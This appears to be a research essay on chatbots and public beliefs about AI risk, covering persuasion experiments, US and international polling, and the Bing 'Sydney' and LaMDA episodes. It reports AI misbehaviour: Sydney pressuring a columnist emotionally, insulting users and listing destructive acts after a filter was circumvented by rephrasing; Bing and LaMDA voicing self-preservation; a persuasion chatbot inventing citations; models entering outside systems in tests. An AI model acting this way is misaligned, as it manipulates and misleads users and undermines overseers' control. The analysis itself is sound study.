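Both experiments show that a chatbot can change beliefs without pretending to be human. Boissin and colleagues conclude that facts and evidence cause the change, but their experiment doesn't establish this because they varied the tone and the label, not the arguments. Better evidence comes from experiments that varied the model's instructions. In *Just the facts*, 1,297 people talked with GPT-4 in eight versions, and the effect on conspiracy beliefs persisted in most of them. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* describes three larger experiments, in which almost 77,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 AI models. Arguments packed with facts and evidence were the most persuasive.

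Those arguments also tended to be less accurate when they contained more information. So an argument's content can persuade people even when it is false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models can also talk people into conspiracy theories.

If beliefs about AI risk work in the same way, what a chatbot says about the danger should matter more than how friendly it sounds. But two differences make this uncertain. A conspiracy theory about COVID-19 usually contains claims that a model can check against good evidence, whereas experts disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. A chatbot is also a product of the industry it would be discussing, so users may distrust its reassurances. Or they may find a warning especially convincing because it comes from an AI.

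Boissin and colleagues also tested only a modestly human-like tone, in an exchange of two rounds. The warm models in the UK trials claimed to have experiences and expressed affection over a month. Someone who regards a chatbot as a friend may give its opinions more weight, but two rounds with an unfamiliar chatbot can't test that.

### Conversations about AI risk itself

No known experiment has had lay people talk with a chatbot about AI risk, or simply use a 2026 model, and then compared their estimates of the chance of a catastrophe with those of people who did neither. The closest study is *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago studied 746 US adults.

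Participants divided a budget among four priorities for AI safety policy. On privacy, for example, they could fund consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, limits on how much data companies collect, or personal ownership of data. In one version, they discussed the budget with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an agent interviewed them and then took part in the discussion on their behalf. They divided the budget before and after each process.

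People moved an average of 15.4% of the budget from one priority to another after joining the discussion themselves, and 13.9% after an agent spoke for them. Each person tried both versions in a random order, so the 1.5-point difference is reasonable evidence that taking part changes people's views slightly more than leaving it to an agent.

The 15.4% is much harder to interpret. No control group divided the budget twice without a discussion in between, and most people would not give exactly the same answer both times. The figure also counts movement in every direction, so random changes add to it instead of cancelling out. Even a real change would not show that people had come to see AI as more or less dangerous, because someone who moves money from surveillance limits to data ownership has changed their priorities rather than their estimate of the danger.

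Some campaigners already use chatbots to persuade people that AI is dangerous. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* (MikhailSamin, 2025) introduces one that answers objections to the idea that AI might kill everyone. ("X-risk-pilling" is slang for convincing someone of an existential risk.) After a reply, the chatbot asks users to rate how helpful it was, from 0 ("Not at all") to 10 ("Completely changed my mind"). The median of the first 24 ratings was 5.

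These ratings are weak evidence of whether the chatbot changes beliefs. The scale combines helpfulness with persuasion, and at least one user gave a zero because they were already convinced. The developer acknowledged that users who leave ratings may not be typical. Users gave no estimate of risk beforehand, and there was no comparison group.

The chatbot also shows how persuasive content can be inaccurate. One commenter reported that it gave broken links and cited a 69% figure and a quotation that did not appear in the paper it named. The developer replied that the chatbot does invent links and survey details, but that nearly all its conversations are about arguments, not surveys.

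Another commenter in a LessWrong discussion of the same chatbot, *We automatically change people's minds on the AI threat*, proposed a better test. Before and after the conversation, people would list the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. The commenter had used this question to test articles and videos, counting people as converted if AI joined their list or moved up it. The question is simple and doesn't mention AI. But someone who has just discussed AI for ten minutes will easily think of it, so AI could move up the list without seeming any more probable than before. A numerical probability would be harder for people to give but would measure their belief about the risk more directly.

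### A trial that would answer the question

An ordinary conversation combines contact with a capable model, the model's warmth, what people learn about its abilities, and any arguments it makes about danger. A good trial would need to separate the effects of these, which researchers could do by randomly assigning lay people to six groups. One group would have no chatbot, and the other five would use the same 2026 model or read text it had written.

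| Group | What people would do | Compare with | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Write about their week | – | – |
| Plain chat | Discuss everyday matters with a model that has a neutral manner | No chatbot | Contact with a current model |
| Warm chat | Discuss the same matters with a friendly, self-disclosing model | Plain chat | Warmth |
| Demonstration | Watch the model complete a difficult task of their choice | Plain chat | Learning what AI can do |
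| Risk discussion | Discuss the arguments for and against an AI catastrophe | Plain chat | The arguments |
| Reading | Read the model's side of someone else's risk discussion | Risk discussion | Taking part in a conversation |

The model in the risk discussion would need to present both sides equally well, or the result would depend on which side the researchers had favoured. The researchers could also add groups in which the model argued for only one side. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion wanted to know whether chatbots are better at persuading people that AI is dangerous or that it is not. The answer would matter if companies or campaigners used chatbots for either purpose.

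The main question should name an outcome and a date, such as "How likely is it that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by 2100?" People should answer it before the conversation, just after it and a month later. They should also estimate the chance of a similar disaster from a pandemic and from nuclear war. If all three estimates rose, the conversation might have made people gloomier in general, or encouraged them to give higher numbers, without changing what they thought about AI.

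Some questions from other studies would be useful to add. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), a study of the effects of reading about AI, asked people whether humans risk losing control of AI and whether safety testing works. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of a talk at Harvard University how large they thought the risk was and how confident they were in that judgement. Confidence is worth measuring because a conversation might make someone much more or less sure of a 10% estimate without changing the estimate itself.

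The researchers should separately measure people's fear of the chatbot, trust in it, general worry about AI, support for regulation, and beliefs about how capable AI is. This would show whether someone could become both fonder of a chatbot and more worried about AI after the same conversation. Some people in each group should answer the risk questions only at the end, because an earlier question about extinction might influence how they interpret the conversation.

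Each group would need about 400 people, or 2,400 in total, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. That is a little more than in the longer UK trial. Since a single session may not be enough, some people should use the model for a month. They would need a comparison group, because public concern about AI has been growing anyway. The researchers should also keep everyone they assigned in the analysis, even people who left early. Boissin and colleagues lost 47.5% of the people who were told they were talking to an expert and 42.7% of those told they were talking to an AI. Such gaps can create differences that the conversation did not cause.

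If the warm chat lowered people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe, that would be good evidence that a feeling about one chatbot can affect beliefs about AI as a whole. If the demonstration raised those estimates, people would be responding to what AI can do. If only the risk discussion changed them, the arguments would matter most, and the reading group's results would show whether the arguments could persuade people without a conversation.

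## Why has public worry grown while chatbot use has spread?

Worry about AI jumped in the United States in the months after ChatGPT's release, before most people had tried it. Chatbot use has since spread widely while overall worry has stayed about the same, rising among young adults and falling among people aged 50 to 64. Heavy users of AI are less negative than other people about its effect on the country, but just as negative about its effect on jobs and privacy.

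### When worry rose

Gottfried and colleagues found in a survey for Pew that 49% of US adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024. The change in the question's wording probably doesn't explain the rise, because the 2024 question covered anyone who had ever used a chatbot, even people who had tried one only once.

To measure worry, Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, with almost all of the rise coming between two surveys. The share was 38% in December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and 52% the following summer, and it has stayed between 50% and 52% since. The 2021 question described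 AI as "computer programs", but every later survey used the same wording (Pew Research Center, 2026), so wording can't explain the jump.

Personal use is unlikely to explain the whole 14-point jump in concern. Only 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, so almost four in five of those users would have had to become more concerned than excited within months. Many people probably became worried because of what they heard about AI. Between 2024 and 2026, chatbot use rose by 16 points, but concern rose by only one point.

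Trends differ among age groups, which the national figure does not show. The table combines McClain and Park's results with figures on use from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026).

| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 and 2026 | More concerned than excited, 2024 and 2026 | Expect AI to reduce US jobs, 2024 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% → 66% | 39% → 55% | 61% → 73% |
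| 30–49 | 41% → 61% | 47% → 51% | 66% → 74% |
| 50–64 | 25% → 42% | 56% → 47% | 69% → 72% |
| 65+ | 12% → 23% | 59% → 59% | 58% → 63% |

Concern rose by far the most among adults under 30, although their chatbot use grew less than that of people aged 50 to 64. The older group took up chatbots quickly and became less concerned.

Many young chatbot users must share this concern. About 34% of adults under 30 don't use chatbots, so even if all of them were more concerned than excited, they would account for only 34 points of the 55% who feel that way. The other 21 points would have to come from users, which means at least three in ten young users are more concerned than excited.

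Other pollsters found different trends. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while Pew's figure hardly changed over a similar period.

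Differences between the survey questions explain some of this. Gallup lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while Quinnipiac offers no such middle answer. Pew asks people to weigh excitement against concern, so someone who becomes less excited can join the "more concerned" group without becoming more worried. The share of Americans who were more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. When Quinnipiac asked about the two feelings separately, 80% were concerned about AI and 35% were excited, so at least 15% were both. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five differently worded surveys and found more negative than positive answers in all of them.

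### How heavy users can be calmer while worry grows

The best evidence on how views differ by use comes from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports a survey that the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania ran twice that year. The center asked respondents what impact AI would have on the United States over the next ten years. Heavy users were people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month. Light users had used it at least once, and non-users never.

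| Group | Negative impact, February–March | Not sure, February–March | Negative impact, June–July | Not sure, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 46% | 23% | 54% | 15% |
| Light users | 47% | 8% | 40% | 7% |
| Heavy users | 34% | 5% | 29% | 5% |
| Everyone | 42% | 9% | 39% | 8% |

People who used AI more were less negative in both surveys. In the first, among people who gave an opinion, about 60% of non-users, 51% of light users and 36% of heavy users expected a negative impact. Light users seem no less negative than non-users when unsure respondents are included, because almost a quarter of non-users were unsure.

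YouGov (2026) found a similar pattern in March. Among regular users of AI, 26% expected it to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society, compared with 51% of occasional users and about 60% of people who had never used it.

These differences can coexist with growing worry. In a hypothetical town of 100 people, heavy use doubles from one year to the next.

| | Heavy users who are worried | Other people who are worried | Whole town |
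|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 6 of 20 (30%) | 36 of 80 (45%) | 42% |
| Year 2 | 16 of 40 (40%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 52% |

Heavy users are less worried than other people in both years, yet worry rises in both groups and in the town as a whole. If the percentage of worried people in each group had stayed the same, the spread of heavy use would have reduced the town's worry from 42% to 39%. Something else raised worry in both groups, and this more than offset the reduction.

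Opposition to data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, rose among both users and non-users. Between the two Annenberg surveys, the share of people opposed to new ones in their area rose from 53% to 64% among non-users and from 48% to 60% among both light and heavy users.

Worry can also rise in both groups without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that, after the first year, 20 of the other people in the town become heavy users, and 8 of them are worried. These newcomers are more likely to be worried than the existing heavy users, but less likely than the people who still don't use AI much. The worried share rises to 35% among heavy users (14 of 40) and 47% among everyone else (28 of 60), although the same 42 people are worried as before. This could easily happen if enthusiasts take up a technology first and more doubtful people follow.

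The changes within Annenberg's groups are weak evidence of whether people changed their minds. Many people moved between groups, and the share who said they had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%. The groups are also small enough for chance to explain the changes. Among the 1,241 people who answered both surveys, the share expecting a negative impact fell by only 1.4 percentage points, which could also be chance. Nobody appears to have published Pew's long-running question split by chatbot use, so we don't know whether concern rose among users in 2023 as it did among the public.

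### Does using AI make people less worried?

Heavy users may be less negative about AI simply because people who like it use it more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that the gap between heavy users and others remains after accounting for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. It also reports that use predicts a less negative outlook, while having heard a lot about AI does not. But none of these factors measures how people felt about AI before they started using it.

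People can use AI without liking it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 27% of Americans use AI every day, while fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision on matters such as loans or parole without human supervision. Katherine Ognyanova, one of the researchers, said that people adopt AI "because it is useful, convenient or expected of us". An office worker whose manager expects everyone to use a chatbot can use it heavily and still dislike the idea. This helps explain how use can grow among worried people, but it also means that liking AI may explain less of the gap between use and worry than one might expect.

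Alternatively, experience may make people less worried about what they can observe. The table shows the share of each Annenberg group that, in June and July, expected a negative impact in several areas.

| Impact on | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Children's safety online | 66% | 63% | 55% |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 57% | 50% | 49% |
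| Employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Personal privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users are much less negative about AI's effect on education, but no less negative about its effect on jobs or privacy. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may have watched it explain fractions to their child, but they can't see whether their employer will hire fewer people next year or what happens to their data. Similarly, in the experiment on first conversations, talking to a chatbot reduced people's fear of it but didn't raise their hopes for society.

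The pattern is harder to explain if heavy users simply like AI, because they should then be more positive about everything. But they may start with a more favourable view of AI, and using it at work may then cancel this out by showing them how many tasks it can do without them.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center takes the results to show that familiarity makes people more favourable towards AI's effect on the country "in the abstract" but not towards its effect on their own neighbourhood, data or job. However, the table's employment question did not ask about people's own jobs. A separate question in the first survey did, and between 38% and 46% of working people in each group were worried about losing their job or some of their hours. This share did not rise or fall steadily with use.

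People are usually more worried about what AI will do to society than about what it will do to them. Gottfried and colleagues found that 40% of adults expected AI to be bad for society and 31% expected it to be bad for them personally. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 70% thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. These people can't be basing their expectations for society only on their own experience. YouGov has found the same difference on many other topics, though, so it may have little to do with AI.

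### Why young adults have become more worried

Young adults may have become more worried about AI because they expect it to reduce jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share expecting AI to reduce jobs rose most among people under 30, who also had the largest rise in concern, and least among people aged 50 to 64, whose concern fell. Four age groups are too few to establish a cause, but concern matched job expectations more closely than it matched chatbot use. Gallup found that the share of people under 30 who expected fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. A shrinking job market would affect people at the start of their careers more because they have more working years ahead and less experience to offer an employer.

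People's own experience with chatbots may also have made them less enthusiastic. In Pew's survey, 20% of adults under 30 said chatbots hurt their creativity, nearly as many as the 25% who said chatbots helped it. Among people aged 50 to 64, 7% said chatbots hurt their creativity and 20% said they helped.

YouGov's results for younger people are quite different from Annenberg's. In YouGov's poll of late May 2026, 45% of adults under 45 expected AI to affect their own lives positively and 32% negatively, and adults under 30 were less opposed to local data centres than older people. In Annenberg's summer survey, people under 30 were the most opposed.

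The conflict may result from how the pollsters recruit people. Anyone can sign up for YouGov's panel, while Pew, Gallup and Annenberg recruit theirs at random. Roser left out polls of volunteers because they can give very misleading results. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel the same question, only 3% did. The three random samples are therefore the better guide, and they all show negative views among young adults.

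### Did the events of 2026 increase concern?

If news drives worry, concern should have risen after the disclosures, warnings and resignations at AI companies between July and October 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by early October, concern that AI could escape human control had become more pressing, and even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown.

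The best comparison shows no increase in public worry. Quinnipiac University asked the same poll question in March and September, and the share of respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life went from 55% to 53%.

Polls about the pace of AI are harder to compare because different organisations ran them. AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's survey centre, ran the most recent one from 24 to 28 September. Labow (2026) reports the results in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

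| Poll | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| YouGov, May–June 2026 | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% |

The share saying "too fast" is almost identical in all three polls. Among people who gave an opinion, it was lower in September (65%) than in the earlier polls (about 75%). This is weak evidence that people became less worried, because those who would have said "not sure" in the other polls may have chosen "about right" in AP-NORC's. Still, the polls show no surge in concern.

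The steady total may hide opposite shifts among Democrats and Republicans. In the YouGov poll, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said that AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 76% and 54% in the AP-NORC poll. Over the same months, President Trump argued against slowing AI down, which may have influenced Republicans. Different pollsters ran the two polls and worded the question differently, so these shifts are only a possibility.

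YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reached a different conclusion in September, when 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans polled called the risks of AI very serious. People may have grown more worried about these risks without changing their view of whether AI does more harm than good in daily life, because news about AI agents escaping control has little to do with whether a chatbot is useful for planning meals.

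Opposition to nearby data centres rose quickly, from 49% to 61% between Annenberg's two surveys, during protests in dozens of states. Views of AI's overall effect on the country stayed the same. The events of 2026 may have changed opinions about particular issues more than general attitudes, which were already negative.

Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival from AI, but there is no earlier figure to compare this with. Roser takes the 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is such a risk. Yet when YouGov asked in late May whether everyone on Earth would die if anybody built an artificial superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people), 22% agreed and 50% disagreed. YouGov concluded that most Americans don't see AI as an existential threat.

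The answers don't fully support either conclusion. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably be very concerned about it and still reject the claim that everyone will certainly die. Respondents didn't estimate the likelihood of extinction in either question, so neither question measures belief about risk very well.

### Fear of AI in other countries

In 2025, Pew found that Americans were more concerned about AI in daily life than people in many of the 24 other countries it surveyed (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*).

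In *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*, Dong, Conway and colleagues asked 500 people in each of the 20 countries how afraid they were, from 0 to 100, of AI working as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist. Average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States (above 64) and lowest in Turkey, Japan and China (below 53). AI judges were among the two most feared in every country, and AI journalists were among the two least feared in 17.

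The researchers proposed that people fear AI in a job when they think it lacks the human qualities the job needs. To test this, they asked people to rate how much each job required eight traits, including warmth, fairness and intelligence, and how much of each trait AI could ever have. They then counted the traits for which AI's rated potential met or exceeded the job's requirement. Fear was about one point lower for each additional match.

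The count explained only 0.4% of the variation in individuals' fear, but about 40% of the variation in average fear of AI across jobs and countries. The latter figure fell to 15% after adjusting for the fact that some jobs arouse more fear everywhere. The count also underestimated the fear of AI judges, which suggests that people object to them for other reasons too.

The researchers found no significant link between people's fear of AI in any of the six jobs and how advanced their country was in AI, as measured by an index of investment, innovation and use. With only 20 countries, though, they could have missed a moderate link.

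These results are about AI in general, not chatbots. Before answering, participants watched a one-minute video that used self-driving cars, Apple's voice assistant Siri and online advertising as examples of AI. People in different countries may use a 100-point scale differently, which would affect comparisons between national averages. Because the researchers surveyed each country only once, their results can't show whether fear in Japan or China rises as more people there start using chatbots.

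## Is a disturbing conversation evidence that AI is dangerous?

A menacing conversation is usually weak evidence that an AI system is dangerous, because a user can lead a harmless chatbot into writing the same words. It can be much stronger evidence that the company behind the chatbot did not know how it would behave. Google's LaMDA and Microsoft's Bing chatbot both wrote that they wanted to go on existing. A Google engineer felt sympathy for LaMDA in 2022, but Bing alarmed many of the people who tested it in February 2023.

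### What Sydney wrote

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023 and let a limited group of testers try it. On the evening of Valentine's Day, Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, talked with it for two hours. Roose (2023) recounted in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* that it called itself Sydney (Microsoft's internal code name), declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. He had trouble sleeping afterwards.

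Roose published the whole transcript, so readers can see what led to the chatbot's disturbing replies. When he first asked about its rules, the chatbot said it felt good about them and would not change any. He then introduced Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", where people hide their darkest desires. The chatbot answered that it was "just a chat mode", but that perhaps it did have a shadow self that wished it could change its rules. Roose pursued this and asked it to be "as unfiltered as possible". It agreed, warned him that "this is not the real me", and wrote that it was tired of its rules and wanted to be free, powerful and alive.

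Roose then asked which destructive acts would satisfy the shadow self. A safety filter deleted the answer, so he asked again and stressed that the question was hypothetical. This time the chatbot listed hacking, spreading misinformation and manipulating users. When he pressed for something more extreme, it described making a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, and the filter deleted that message too. Roose pointed out that the chatbot had no means of doing any of these things.

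In his column, Roose wrote that the chatbot's declaration of love came "out of nowhere". In the transcript, the declaration comes soon after he tells it "i trust you and i like you!" and asks for a secret it has never told anyone. He did much less to prompt what followed. He told it he was happily married, then tried to talk about films, programming languages and a new rake, but the chatbot kept returning to love.

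The chatbot was hostile to other testers. It insisted to one that the year was 2022, demanded an apology when the user corrected it, and wrote, "I have been a good Bing." Thompson (2023) discussed this exchange with Roose in a podcast interview. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, Associated Press reporter O'Brien described a growing number of complaints about insults. The chatbot had compared O'Brien to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin. According to WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023), he knew that it could not think or feel but still found its hostility deeply unsettling.

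Roose's beliefs changed as well as his feelings. He had tested half a dozen chatbots, understood roughly how they worked, and was sure the next day that Sydney was not sentient. But he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with these models, and worried instead that they would learn to influence people, sometimes persuading them to do harm.

Microsoft blamed long conversations for the chatbot's disturbing replies. *The new Bing & Edge*, the company's blog post about the first week of testing, said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the user's tone. On 17 February Microsoft limited users to five exchanges per session, and the chatbot began to decline questions about its feelings. Microsoft raised the limit to six within days, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Microsoft is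 Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back*.

### Sympathy for LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began talking to LaMDA in 2021 to test whether it would use discriminatory or hateful language. *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022) describes how he came to believe that LaMDA was a person. He invited a lawyer to represent it. Shortly before Google cut off his account, he wrote to a mailing list of 200 people, calling LaMDA "a sweet kid" and asking them to take care of it. Google said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and a lot of evidence against it. The company later fired him (Prater, 2022, *Google's AI chatbot*). Almost all AI researchers thought he was wrong, according to *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* (Kahn, 2022).

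Lemoine's main evidence was an interview published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022). In it, LaMDA describes a "very deep fear of being turned off" and says that this would be "exactly like death". But Lemoine and a collaborator had combined several sessions into one and edited some of their own questions, but not LaMDA's replies. Near the start, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient and asked whether that was true, and LaMDA agreed. It also claimed to enjoy spending time with friends and family, which it could not have done.

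When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that she had never treated it like one, "So it thought you wanted it to be a robot." This explanation undermines his evidence, since LaMDA could equally have called itself a person because he wanted it to be one.

In a similar statement, Bing reportedly told a user named Marvin von Hagen that if it had to choose between his survival and its own, it would probably choose its own (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*). People reacted differently to Bing's stated choice than to the fear LaMDA described. This fits the experiments in which people felt more concern for an AI that seemed to have feelings and more threatened by one that seemed to act independently.

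Yet an AI determined to avoid shutdown would be dangerous whether it expressed this as a threat or a fear, and whether or not it was conscious. Anyone who takes Bing's threat as a warning should therefore find LaMDA's stated fear nearly as worrying, and the reason for dismissing LaMDA's fear as empty words also applies to Bing's threat.

### Was the chatbot playing a role?

Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot that seems to want love or survival is playing a character who wants those things. A language model calculates which words are likely to come next, given all the text so far. In a chatbot, that text begins with hidden instructions that describe a character, such as a friendly assistant, and the model continues the dialogue as that character probably would. Every message from the user adds to the description, so a user can change the character without meaning to. Novels, films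 and web pages contain many rejected lovers who plead and threatened machines that fight back, and a model trained on such text can continue either story fluently.

*How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* (McGregor, 2023) similarly compares the chatbot in Roose's transcript to an improv performer, who accepts whatever a partner makes up and builds on it. In hidden instructions, Microsoft told the chatbot to be positive and engaging, while Roose asked it for a dark hidden self. The safety filter's refusals probably became part of the text and pulled the chatbot away from the subject. But each new question about the shadow self made the refusals a smaller part of the conversation, until the chatbot took on the dark character.

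The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor knows the part in advance. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a guessing game in which the user asks a chatbot to think of an object, then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A person would choose an object and stick to it, but the chatbot gives answers that are consistent with its earlier ones without choosing an object. If the user gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits its earlier answers.

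Sydney's secret may have been like that object. If Roose had been able to generate the reply again, the chatbot might have confessed to something else. Elsewhere in the transcript, it clearly invents things as it goes. It says that three people named Alice, Bob and Carol built and trained it, and it tells a funny story about each. When Roose says he can't find them on the companies' websites, it replies that these are false names they use for security.

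This account explains very well why nobody should infer a hidden wish from a chatbot's words, but it is less good at predicting what a chatbot will write. McGregor argues that the hidden rules, the earlier messages or the statistics of online speech can explain every reply in the transcript. The same factors could have explained a polite refusal just as easily, so this explanation would not have helped Microsoft foresee what the chatbot wrote.

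Shanahan and colleagues wrote mainly about models before companies train them further to be helpful and polite, and they thought it was unclear how well their account applies after that training. They cite research in which some training of this kind made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Shanahan's later paper *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) suggests that a longer lifetime and a lasting memory could make playing a character with needs more like really having them. The account is therefore more reliable for Bing in 2023 than for an AI agent that works for days and remembers what it did.

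A model that is only playing a part can still cause real harm. Someone tricked by a chatbot into sending money to a fraudster loses it whether or not the chatbot meant to deceive them. Shanahan and colleagues warn that a model with access to email or a bank account could do serious damage while acting out the familiar story of an AI that turns on people to save itself.

### What the episode revealed about Microsoft

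People can be alarmed by the Bing episode without believing that the chatbot wanted anything. Microsoft, one of the world's largest companies, had released a product that insulted its users and professed love to one of them, and the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that he did not know why. The chatbot also broke hidden instructions, reproduced by McGregor, to avoid controversial replies and never disclose the name Sydney. Neither these rules nor the safety filter Microsoft had added gave the company reliable control.

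Microsoft may have had a warning of such problems from an earlier test, although Scott said they "would be impossible to discover in the lab". *'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) describes a complaint that a user in India posted on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch. The user had quarrelled with a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney, which replied with the words in the article's title. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing an earlier chatbot under that name in India since late 2020.

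Another Microsoft executive, Yusuf Mehdi, told NPR that there had been only "a handful of examples" among a million testers. Most of those testers would have had no chance to see the problem because they asked a few short questions and left. According to Microsoft, only about 1% of chats had 50 or more messages. The share of long, personal conversations that went wrong would be far more informative than the share of all testers who complained.

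Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, told NPR that this was not a responsible way to release a product that would interact with so many people. But Microsoft had given only testers access, and it changed the chatbot within days. The episode is still good evidence that a company can release an AI system without knowing how it will behave, which matters more as companies give such systems the power to act.

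### How much should a transcript change a belief?

Bayes' rule is a formula from probability theory for working out how far a piece of evidence should change a belief. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a chatbot is dangerous, meaning it would cause serious harm given the opportunity. They then read a menacing transcript. How much they should change their mind depends on how likely a dangerous chatbot would be to produce such a transcript, compared with a harmless one.

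In a hypothetical example, 100 of 1,000 chatbots are dangerous and 900 are harmless. A determined user could get a menacing transcript from 90% of the dangerous ones (90) and 80% of the harmless ones (720). Only 90 of the 810 menacing transcripts, about 11%, come from dangerous chatbots. A reader who sees one of these transcripts should therefore raise their estimate that the chatbot is dangerous from 10% to about 11%. The table repeats the calculation for other observations.

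| Observation | Probability if dangerous | Probability if harmless | Belief afterwards, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A menacing transcript from a user who provoked the chatbot | 0.9 | 0.8 | 11% |
| Behaviour that is rare in harmless systems | 0.6 | 0.1 | 40% |
| A pleasant chat about everyday matters | 0.8 | 0.9 | 9% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio between the two probabilities. In this example, a dangerous system is less likely to show the rare behaviour than to produce a menacing transcript, but the rare behaviour is much better evidence because harmless systems seldom show it. A pleasant chat about a holiday is about as weak as evidence as a menacing one, since almost any chatbot can be polite on that subject. Staying calm under provocation would be somewhat better evidence of safety. If the menacing transcript has the probabilities in the table, a calm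 reply to the same provocation has a probability of 0.1 for a dangerous system and 0.2 for a harmless one, so belief that the system is dangerous should fall to about 5%. This assumes that a dangerous system would not recognise the test and behave well on purpose.

A figure as high as 0.8 is plausible for a harmless system, both because of the role-play account and because so many people try to provoke menacing replies. If a harmless chatbot produced a menacing reply in only one of every 100 attempts, a person who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Among a million testers, somebody almost certainly would, and other people would read that person's transcript. But if a chatbot menaced someone on the first attempt, after being asked for a recipe, the figure for a harmless system might be closer to 0.1, and the same words would be much stronger evidence of danger.

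Ten independent transcripts, each with the probabilities in the table, would raise belief from 10% to only about 27%. Transcripts from users who copy one another's prompts on the same chatbot are far from independent, so the tenth may add almost no evidence beyond the first.

The same conversation can be weak evidence for one conclusion and strong evidence for another. A company that could predict its chatbot's behaviour would rarely release one that told a columnist to leave his wife, so Roose's transcript strongly suggests that Microsoft could not predict what its chatbot would do. The transcript is also good evidence for part of Roose's new worry, because only a system capable of sustained emotional pressure could have written those messages. It does not establish that such pressure changes what people do, and Roose himself told the chatbot that he did not love it.

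Emotional reactions do not follow this arithmetic. Roose lost sleep over a conversation that should barely have changed his estimate of whether the chatbot was dangerous, and Lemoine's affection for LaMDA was no better a guide to the risk. People who judge risk by how a conversation feels may treat a menacing transcript as if it were the evidence in the table's second row, or let a month of friendly chats reassure them far more than it should.

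A system's actions can be more informative than its statements. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that its models had acted recklessly when they entered real outside systems during tests, and that it should not have relied only on the models' statements to judge what they believed.

### What to ask of any transcript

Four questions help a reader decide how much weight a transcript deserves.

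| Question | Why it matters in these cases |
|---|---|
| What were the full prompts? | Roose published all his messages but could not see Microsoft's hidden instructions. Lemoine edited some of his questions. |
| How many attempts did the user make? | A Bing user called mirobin kept restarting sessions and revising the opening prompt for about an hour before getting the conversation they shared. |
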